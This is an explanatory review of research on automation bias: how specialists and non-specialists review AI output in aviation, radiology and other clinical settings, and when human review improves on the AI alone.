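# Does Expertise Protect Against AI Errors? Specialist and Non-Specialist Review of AI Output

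## Human review, automation bias and kinds of expertise

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence have a person check its output before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor looks over a computer's reading of a scan, a lawyer reads through a drafted brief, and a caseworker considers a risk score. Psychologists have studied for about three decades how readily people follow a machine that is wrong, but whether knowing the subject protects them is less settled than one might expect.

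Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, put 265 physicians in roughly the following situation. Software has marked a nodule, a small round shadow that might be cancer, on a chest X-ray at a spot where two ribs merely overlap. The marked X-ray goes to a radiologist, who reads such images daily, and to an emergency doctor, who often looks at chest X-rays but has much less training in reading them. Either doctor may dismiss the mark or order a CT scan that the patient does not need.

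### Review, validation and automation bias

Having a person review an AI output before it takes effect is usually called having a human in the loop, whatever that person knows about the subject. If the reviewer is trained in the specific task the AI performs, the arrangement can be called a domain expert in the loop, though this is a descriptive label and not a settled technical term. For reading X-rays, a radiologist is this kind of reviewer, or task expert, while an emergency doctor is a non-task expert, meaning a professional qualified in another field or specialty.

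Validation, unlike the review of individual outputs, means testing whether a tool performs adequately for its stated purpose, on the cases it will be used on and with its intended users. It takes place before and during use. People confuse validation with review partly because of how developers test. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* notes that developers evaluate the predictions of radiology software in isolation, while in hospitals a physician usually stands between the prediction and the patient. A tool can therefore have an excellent test record without anyone knowing how well it and the doctor perform together. Where a regulator accepts the doctor's review as a reason to ask for less testing, the doctor takes on, case by case, part of the validation.

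Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong automated advice, as the emergency doctor does by ordering the CT scan for a pair of overlapping ribs. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, another X-ray might show a little air around the top of the lung, the sign of a partial collapse, in a region where readers often miss disease. The software marks nothing, so the doctor does not look there and the patient goes home. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when the system calls a case normal. Omission errors are also hard to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

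Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that a response counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine. This condition matters a good deal when comparing experts with outsiders. A pilot who obeys a navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but not if no contrary evidence is available. Jovchevski et al. also distinguish a weak form, in which the person never consults the evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees the conflict and defers to the machine anyway.

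X-rays fit this scheme badly. Both doctors have the evidence against the false nodule in front of them on the film, but a doctor who cannot tell overlapping ribs from a nodule cannot interpret it. That doctor may agree with the software because they see no reason to disagree, rather than because of bias. The patient gets the same unnecessary scan either way, but telling the doctor to be more vigilant would help only if the cause were bias.

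### From cockpits to language models

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and had an automated checklist recommend shutting down the engine that was not burning. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

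Mosier then worked for several years with Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, in a programme with NASA. *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of professional pilots with colleagues, defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking information. In one set of simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alert display announced an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would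 be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots therefore knew the rule and broke it. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots also "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. Mosier argues that experience can work against pilots here because it shapes what they expect to see. The 1998 study also found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. These pilots were working in their own field with familiar instruments, so much of the early evidence for automation bias is about task experts.

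Making pilots accountable in the experiment did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable on their own checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this result came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

The flights did not show how many of the missed events the pilots would have missed without automation. Skitka's *Automation*, the programme's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that addressed this question with 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were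 always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none. They did not assume the aid was always right. They estimated its accuracy at about 82%, below the actual 94%. The group with the aid still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. A tool can improve average performance and still cause errors that people would not have made without it, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch the tool's mistakes.

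A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some were told they must verify every directive, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced errors of either kind. Teaching students about automation bias beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 of six, but did not reduce omissions. Undergraduates earning course credit have less at stake than an airline crew, so the effect sizes may not carry over, but Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which the problem persisted among two-person crews of real pilots.

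The same pattern has appeared in medicine with clinical software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports another study, in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts wrong readings that clinicians accepted and the second counts only cases in which they had already reached the right answer.

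Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, write fluent and confident prose. This might worsen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested the idea directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a then state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice in which researchers could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had none. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about error-catching, because the comparison covers all consultations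 and does not separate out those where the chatbot was wrong.

The broadest recent assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They also conclude that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability, but they do not list the reviewer's expertise as a factor. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably, neither of which is a measure of subject knowledge.

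Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) reach a compatible view in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, using case studies of cars, airliners and missile defence. They write that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error.

### Four things that pass for expertise

Much of the disagreement about whether experts resist bad advice comes from the word "expert", which has at least four meanings. The first is skill at the task, such as how well a person reads an X-ray without help. The second is years of experience in a field, which usually brings skill but is not a measure of it. The third is a qualification in a different field, such as an emergency doctor's when the task is reading X-rays. The fourth is some knowledge of how AI systems work and where they tend to fail.

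In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 324 cases and measured several kinds of expertise separately. AI assistance improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

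Skill was no better a predictor of how AI affected radiologists' performance. When skill and the effect of AI are measured on the same cases, the weakest readers seem to gain most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly without AI will probably do better the next time, whatever the software contributes. When Yu and colleagues used separate sets of cases for the two measurements, the apparent link largely vanished. The study measured the overall effect of assistance, which depends only partly on resistance to wrong advice. Every participant was a radiologist, so the study provides no evidence of how someone from outside radiology would fare.

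Experience within a field seems to help in some studies. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and primary care physicians diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI. On the study's index, a value above 1 means that the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. Students scored 1.4, physicians with up to five years of clinical work 1.2, those with six to ten years 1.1, and those with eleven or more 0.9. Together with the findings on experienced pilots' omission errors, this suggests that the effect of experience depends on the job and the type of error.

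Familiarity with AI does not by itself protect people from its errors. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot himself and wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in messages and calls. Few people can have known more about the product. A doctor may likewise know that language models invent things and still be unable to tell whether a particular diagnosis is invented. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of a countermeasure in 72 AI-trained physicians, which would have little purpose if their training were enough.

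The most damaging confusion is between juniors and outsiders. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a September 2026 review of medical education, groups them together, stating that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI outputs. But a junior radiologist looking at a film is learning a systematic way to search it, knows at least the names of the usual traps, and mainly lacks practice, which the job will supply. A senior cardiologist looking at the same film has decades of clinical judgement and knows a great deal about hearts, but has not had a radiologist's training, which another ten years of cardiology will not provide.

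Junior doctors and senior doctors from another specialty may also err differently. A junior may defer to the software out of self-doubt, while a senior doctor who is used to being right could overrule it with no better grounds. This is conjecture, and a study of trainees cannot test it. Results on juniors show the effect of having less of the relevant expertise, so they do not settle how people with plenty of a different kind would perform.

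This raises three questions. The first is whether specialists catch AI errors in their own field. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine are reason enough not to assume that they do. The second is whether professionals from other fields catch these errors when they have good judgement but lack the skill the task requires. The third is whether either kind of review can replace validation, so that an organisation could use an untested tool, relying on the reviewer to catch its errors.

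## How a reviewer catches an AI error

In a few seconds, a doctor who correctly dismisses a false nodule marked by the software notices that the mark might be wrong, recognises the shadow as two crossing ribs, trusts that reading over the software's, and decides not to order a CT scan. The check can fail at any of these steps, and lack of knowledge matters more at some than at others.

### Notice, answer, trust, act

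A reviewer needs some sign of an error to notice it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes the availability of such signs from the overseer's ability to pick them out. An emergency doctor who cannot tell crossing ribs from a nodule lacks that ability, even though the signs are available.

Doubt can also come from knowing where AI tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle chatbot errors, distinguishes doubt about an answer that contradicts what the person knows from doubt about a whole type of content, such as figures or citations. Someone from another field knows few facts that a wrong answer would contradict, but they may still know that chatbots invent references, and can look up those in a text they otherwise cannot judge.

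A reviewer who doubts the AI's answer still needs a better one. A specialist can often recall it, while other people have to look it up or ask someone. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempting a check from succeeding at it. A doctor who looks up an unfamiliar drug interaction may misread the table and return to the AI's answer more confident than before. The difficulty of this step also depends on the task. If the only possible outputs are "nodule" and "no nodule", rejecting the wrong one gives the reviewer the right one. A reviewer who correctly rejects a treatment plan, however, may still write a worse one.

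Even a reviewer who has the right answer may not trust it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The page stated which of the five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark. In one version, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the 5 were about 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had suggested it. In the paper's regression, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by an estimated 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

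Every teacher in that experiment knew enough to correct the mark. Much of the error had nothing to do with AI, since teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the 5 also stayed well short of the fair mark.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Across five experiments, people with AI advice almost stopped saying they did not know, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they gave correct answers about a third as often as people without the AI, so some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying participants for accuracy made them overrule the AI more often.

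A reviewer who knows little has a further reason to defer to the AI, and it is often a good one. If the AI is usually right and the reviewer would be guessing, following the AI is sensible, but it lets all of the AI's errors through.

Finally, the reviewer has to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or change an output as separate requirements. In the data-labelling experiment, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more work. Subject knowledge probably matters less at this step than at the earlier ones, although a doctor who cannot explain an objection may find it harder to press it with a colleague.

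Most experiments record only the end of this sequence. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether people had doubts or checked anything. When a non-specialist follows wrong advice in such a study, the result rarely shows whether the person missed the error, had no alternative, or had one but did not trust it.

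### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can catch many errors just by rejecting a lot of output. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with decisions under uncertainty, separates this from skill at spotting errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed the theory as a framework for human review of AI.

Suppose that each output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more wrong on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer picks a cut-off and rejects everything above it. Sensitivity is how far apart the right and wrong outputs seem to the reviewer. The criterion is where the reviewer sets the cut-off, which reflects a general readiness to reject.

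Researchers calculate both from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is here the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formulas are:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

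A reviewer who rejects correct and incorrect outputs equally often has a sensitivity (d′) of zero. The criterion (c) is higher for reviewers who need more evidence before rejecting an output.

Suppose a specialist rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. An outsider also rejects 2% of right outputs but only 20% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.2. The hospital then warns the outsider that the AI makes mistakes. The outsider becomes more willing to reject outputs but learns nothing about X-rays, so d′ stays at 1.2. If the outsider now catches 40% of the errors, the theory implies that they also reject about 7% of right outputs, up from 2%. To match the specialist's 60%, the outsider would have to reject about 17% of right outputs.

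Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed that an AI's recommendations can shift the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. They asked 290 lay people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, sometimes with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present than people working alone. Neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift, but a sample of lay people is not enough to support that conclusion.

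Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested real warnings in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, in which 400 people answered difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each participant answered alone, saw advice from a language model that was deliberately wrong some of the time, and answered again. Highlighting the model's uncertain words or withholding its final answer generally made people rely less on both good and bad advice, the pattern expected from a shift in criterion. A plain reminder to verify the information helped people tell good advice from bad on the logic questions, but not on the bean estimates.

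A warning can therefore help people who are able to check the AI's output but don't. This may explain the more encouraging results of Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Their participants classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, which people can do well without help. Participants followed the AI's errors less when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, and a general warning also helped. In the third experiment, however, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI.

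Some warnings may not even make reviewers more cautious. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers on AI-generated information did little to reduce trust, and that some readers took them as a sign of honesty. Blanchard and colleagues judge that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail look more promising, though the evidence is limited. Because they indicate which outputs to doubt, they could help reviewers distinguish errors from correct outputs as well as make them more cautious.

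### When review beats the AI alone

Whether a reviewer improves on the AI depends on the AI's accuracy (p), the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects (the correction rate, r) and the share of right outputs the reviewer makes wrong (the spoiling rate, f). For yes-or-no outputs, r and f are the same as the hit and false-alarm rates above. For open-ended work, r can be lower than the hit rate, because a reviewer can reject a wrong answer without finding a right one.

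Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the underlying arithmetic. A final decision is right either because the person followed a right recommendation or because the person overrode a wrong one. The AI is right in a share p of cases, and the reviewer leaves 1 − f of those intact. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − p, and the reviewer repairs a share r of those. Hence:

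final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r

Review improves on the accuracy of the AI alone, p, only if the reviewer corrects more wrong decisions than they make right ones wrong. This condition is (1 − p)r > pf, where r is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer makes wrong.

If the same hypothetical specialist and outsider each review 1,000 outputs from an AI that is right 95% of the time, both change 19 of the 950 correct outputs to wrong ones. The specialist corrects 30 of the 50 errors and ends with 961 right decisions. The outsider corrects 10 and ends with 941, fewer than the 950 the AI gets right without review. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, there are 300 errors to find, and both reviewers clearly improve on it.

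| Reviewer (invented figures) | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Final accuracy, AI at 95% | Final accuracy, AI at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Specialist | 60% | 2% | 96.1% | 86.6% |
| Outsider | 20% | 2% | 94.1% | 74.6% |
| Outsider after a warning | 40% | 7% | about 90% | about 77% |

The warning makes the outsider more useful when the AI is poor and more harmful when it is good. At these rates, the unwarned outsider stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes about 91%, and the specialist once it passes about 97%. An organisation can only tell whether its reviewers help by testing the AI to find its accuracy, p. Even a reviewer who improves on a poor AI can leave many errors, since the outsider who raises accuracy from 70% to 74.6% still leaves about one decision in four wrong.

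The formula treats all errors as equal, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan. A hospital might accept a little spoiling, and even a drop in overall accuracy, to catch more of the dangerous errors. A reviewer's r and f may also change when a better tool arrives. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones.

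Spoiling, in which reviewers override good outputs, gets less attention than automation bias but matters more as AI improves. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that reviewers do this partly because they want to contribute something and partly because they underestimate the system. Regulators ask for human review of AI systems, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes that developers often build these systems to make better decisions than human experts can.

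In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

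With the AI at 90%, participants reached 81%, so they made more correct outputs wrong than wrong outputs correct. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than participants did unaided. In the last block every AI output was wrong, so the final accuracy of 58% is also the correction rate. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the AI's decline. The half who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's did no better overall. As the AI got worse, their confidence in those first answers fell, although the answers did not get worse. Their confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one also paired sounds with mismatched images, so the AI's errors may not account for all of the final drop.

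### The Vaccaro meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose among set options, as they do in most review. In tasks where people created something, the estimate was positive but too uncertain to rule out zero.

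People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

A weak AI leaves more errors to repair, which may explain part of this pattern. But one set of experiments held the AI's accuracy at 73% across different tasks. People who could identify birds with 81% accuracy on their own reached 90% with the AI. People who could detect fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own reached 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference had to come from how many of its errors people repaired and how many of its right answers they spoiled.

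This supports the idea that skill at the task helps people catch errors, but only indirectly, because it compares different tasks rather than specialists and outsiders on the same one. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, this time covering only generative AI. They used AI agents to find papers and extract the results, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison uses only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers' audits of the agents' work were also small, covering 30 papers per stage. Still, the newer experiments hardly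 overlap with the old ones, so the 2024 result does not seem to be specific to earlier tools.

### Measures of reliance and the floor effect

Studies of reliance on AI report several measures that sound alike. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) catalogued them across 22 experiments. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often people change their first answer after seeing the AI's advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. A third measure, usually called over-reliance, counts only agreement with wrong advice, but it doesn't distinguish people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone.

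In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) devised two scores for how people respond to AI advice. Participants answer alone, see the advice and answer again. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which participants adopt the advice. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer. Both scores leave out cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start.

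Relative self-reliance isolates the trust step well, but it differs from the correction rate, and confusing the two can reverse a comparison. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI gives 100 wrong outputs. A specialist would have got 80 of those cases right alone and keeps the right answer in 56 of them, for a relative self-reliance of 70%. An outsider would have got 20 right alone and keeps the right answer in 16, for a relative self-reliance of 80%. The outsider scores higher on resisting bad advice but makes only 16 correct decisions, while the specialist makes 56.

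A combined score can also mislead an organisation that wants its reviewers to catch errors, because it can rise just because they accept right advice more often. This happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The share of wrong advice that people overrode did not improve. It was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

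The outsider's high score is related to the floor effect, in which performance is already so low that it can't fall much further. Suppose wrong advice cuts specialists' accuracy from 90% to 60% and outsiders' from 25% to 20%. The specialists lose 30 points and the outsiders only 5, but the outsiders had few right answers to lose. Bo and colleagues' logic questions came close to this situation, since people scored 36% unaided and guessing would have given 20%. A small drop among non-specialists is therefore weak evidence of resistance unless the study also reports how they did without the AI.

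Recording the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's advice solves much of this, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. But 20 of the 22 also used novices, so the method has seldom been applied to specialists. It also changes the task. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and many real decisions have no separate human judgement before the AI's advice arrives. For example, a doctor may open an X-ray that the software has already marked.

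## Specialists checking AI in their own field

Specialists should be good at catching AI errors because they can usually recognise a wrong answer and supply a better one. Some experiments show them doing so.

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, showed 21 endoscopists 504 videos of growths in the bowel and asked them to judge whether each was an adenoma, the kind that can turn into cancer. The doctors saw every video twice, at least two weeks apart, and the second time they also saw the verdict of an AI that was right about 85% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Right advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.5, while wrong advice divided them by about 1.9.

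The doctors managed this partly because the AI's verdict could change as the video played, and they took such changes as a sign of uncertainty. When the verdict differed from a doctor's earlier diagnosis, the doctor switched to it 28% of the time if it seemed very uncertain and 89% of the time if it seemed very certain. This was sensible, because the AI was right in 67% of the cases where its verdict seemed very uncertain and 91% of those where it seemed very certain. Reverberi and colleagues warn that a system whose apparent confidence was unrelated to its accuracy could mislead doctors who read it this way.

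Specialists can also learn where a tool tends to fail. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, had 18 people label the medical terms in hospital notes. They call the participants clinicians, although 14 were still medical students. The task requires medical knowledge, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or mental status, and there are more than 400,000 possible labels. Software suggested ten labels for each term, and participants could search for others. They searched only 17% of the time when the right label was among the ten, but more than 80% of the time when it was not.

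The researchers then deleted the right label from some lists where the software would normally have included it. Participants given these lists searched for the affected terms less often (73% of the time) and got 53% of them right, compared with 76% for people who had the full lists or no lists. Those given the altered lists had learned which terms the software often got wrong, which protected them from its usual errors but made them less suspicious when it failed on a term it normally handled well.

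### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The results in mammography are much worse. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

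| Radiologists | Correct grades with right suggestions | Correct grades with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so those cases alone would not show the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

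Radiologists would probably have misgraded some of the 12 mammograms without any suggestion, so the advice may not account for the whole drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the result. These conditions could have made the drop larger or smaller than it would be in a clinic. Radiologists may take more care with real patients, but they also have more chance to become suspicious of a system that is wrong in three cases out of ten than of one that is wrong in one out of a hundred. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced radiologists can be badly misled, but weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

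When an AI misses a problem, a specialist has no suggestion to disagree with. The same review describes an experiment on these omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled less often and for less time when they reviewed these cases.

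This comparison is better controlled than the one in Dratsch's experiment because the same people also read the same images without the AI. They had the skill to find most of the missed cancers, but they looked less closely when they had the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had included more errors than a reader would normally see.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which physicians received the same wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so specialists are not necessarily more easily misled by AI than by people.

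### More and less experience in the same field

Dratsch's results and the earlier study of ear infections both suggest that experience in a field gives partial protection. Two more recent studies also suggest this, though neither is strong.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Radiographers take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Participants gave their own answer, saw a map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then saw its diagnosis. The researchers deliberately used a weak AI, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

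When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, both groups gained about equally, 13.0 points for the students and 14.7 for the radiographers, so the radiographers' smaller loss does not seem to come from ignoring the AI altogether.

However, the overall difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. Viewing conditions were also poor, since the study ran online in 2021 and about 43% of participants looked at the X-rays on a phone. The AI gave its confidence as a percentage, which was 99.3% for one wrong diagnosis. Such high confidence could make an error harder to reject, although confidence was a useful clue for the endoscopists in Reverberi's experiment.

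Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians the records of four children each and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. About half the clinicians had completed their medical training. For two of the children, software highlighted relevant behaviours in the notes and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians made the right decision 67% of the time and trainees never did.

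Those percentages are based on six decisions by trained clinicians and four by trainees, so one or two different answers would have changed them considerably. The wrong suggestions also came from only two cases. In one, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Despite the statement in the notes, four of the six participants who saw the suggestion made the wrong decision, as did three of the six who read the same notes without it.

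Reverberi and colleagues' colonoscopy experiment gives the opposite result. Of the 21 endoscopists, 10 were experts with at least five years of colonoscopy experience, and 11 were non-experts who had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. Wrong advice from the AI cut the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis to 45% of their odds without it, and the non-experts' odds to 63%. Right advice also helped the non-experts slightly more, so they separated good advice from bad better than the experts did.

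The experts were more willing than the non-experts to accept the AI's verdict of "adenoma" when it was wrong. With the AI's help, they recognised more real adenomas but got no better at recognising harmless growths, whereas the non-experts improved at both. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being prudent. Missing an adenoma could leave a patient with a growth that becomes cancer, while mistaking a harmless growth for an adenoma usually has milder consequences.

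This explanation is plausible. It would mean that the experts changed their criterion for calling a growth an adenoma, and that their "failures" were partly a choice about which errors to risk. But Reverberi and colleagues offered it to make sense of a result they found counterintuitive, and they did not ask the doctors why they changed their minds. The odds are also relative to each group's own starting point. The experts were more accurate to begin with, and the AI brought the non-experts only to about the level the experts had reached without it.

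More experience in the same field seems to help people reject wrong advice, but how much it helps varies greatly between tasks. The advantage can disappear when experts think one kind of error is much worse than another.

### Pre-filled work

The experiments so far mostly asked people to judge one answer at a time. Much professional work instead involves correcting a document that software has partly completed, so the reviewer also has to notice what is missing. Levy and colleagues tested this in the second part of their experiment by giving most participants notes in which software had already marked and labelled some terms. Participants could accept, change or delete each suggestion, and had to mark any remaining terms themselves.

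Participants corrected most of the wrong labels, and the median participant accepted only 17% of them. Some of the errors they accepted were obvious on a second look. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software had labelled "persistent" as mental perseverance, and ten participants accepted it. They could have opened the definition with one click but did not. Flagging some labels as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

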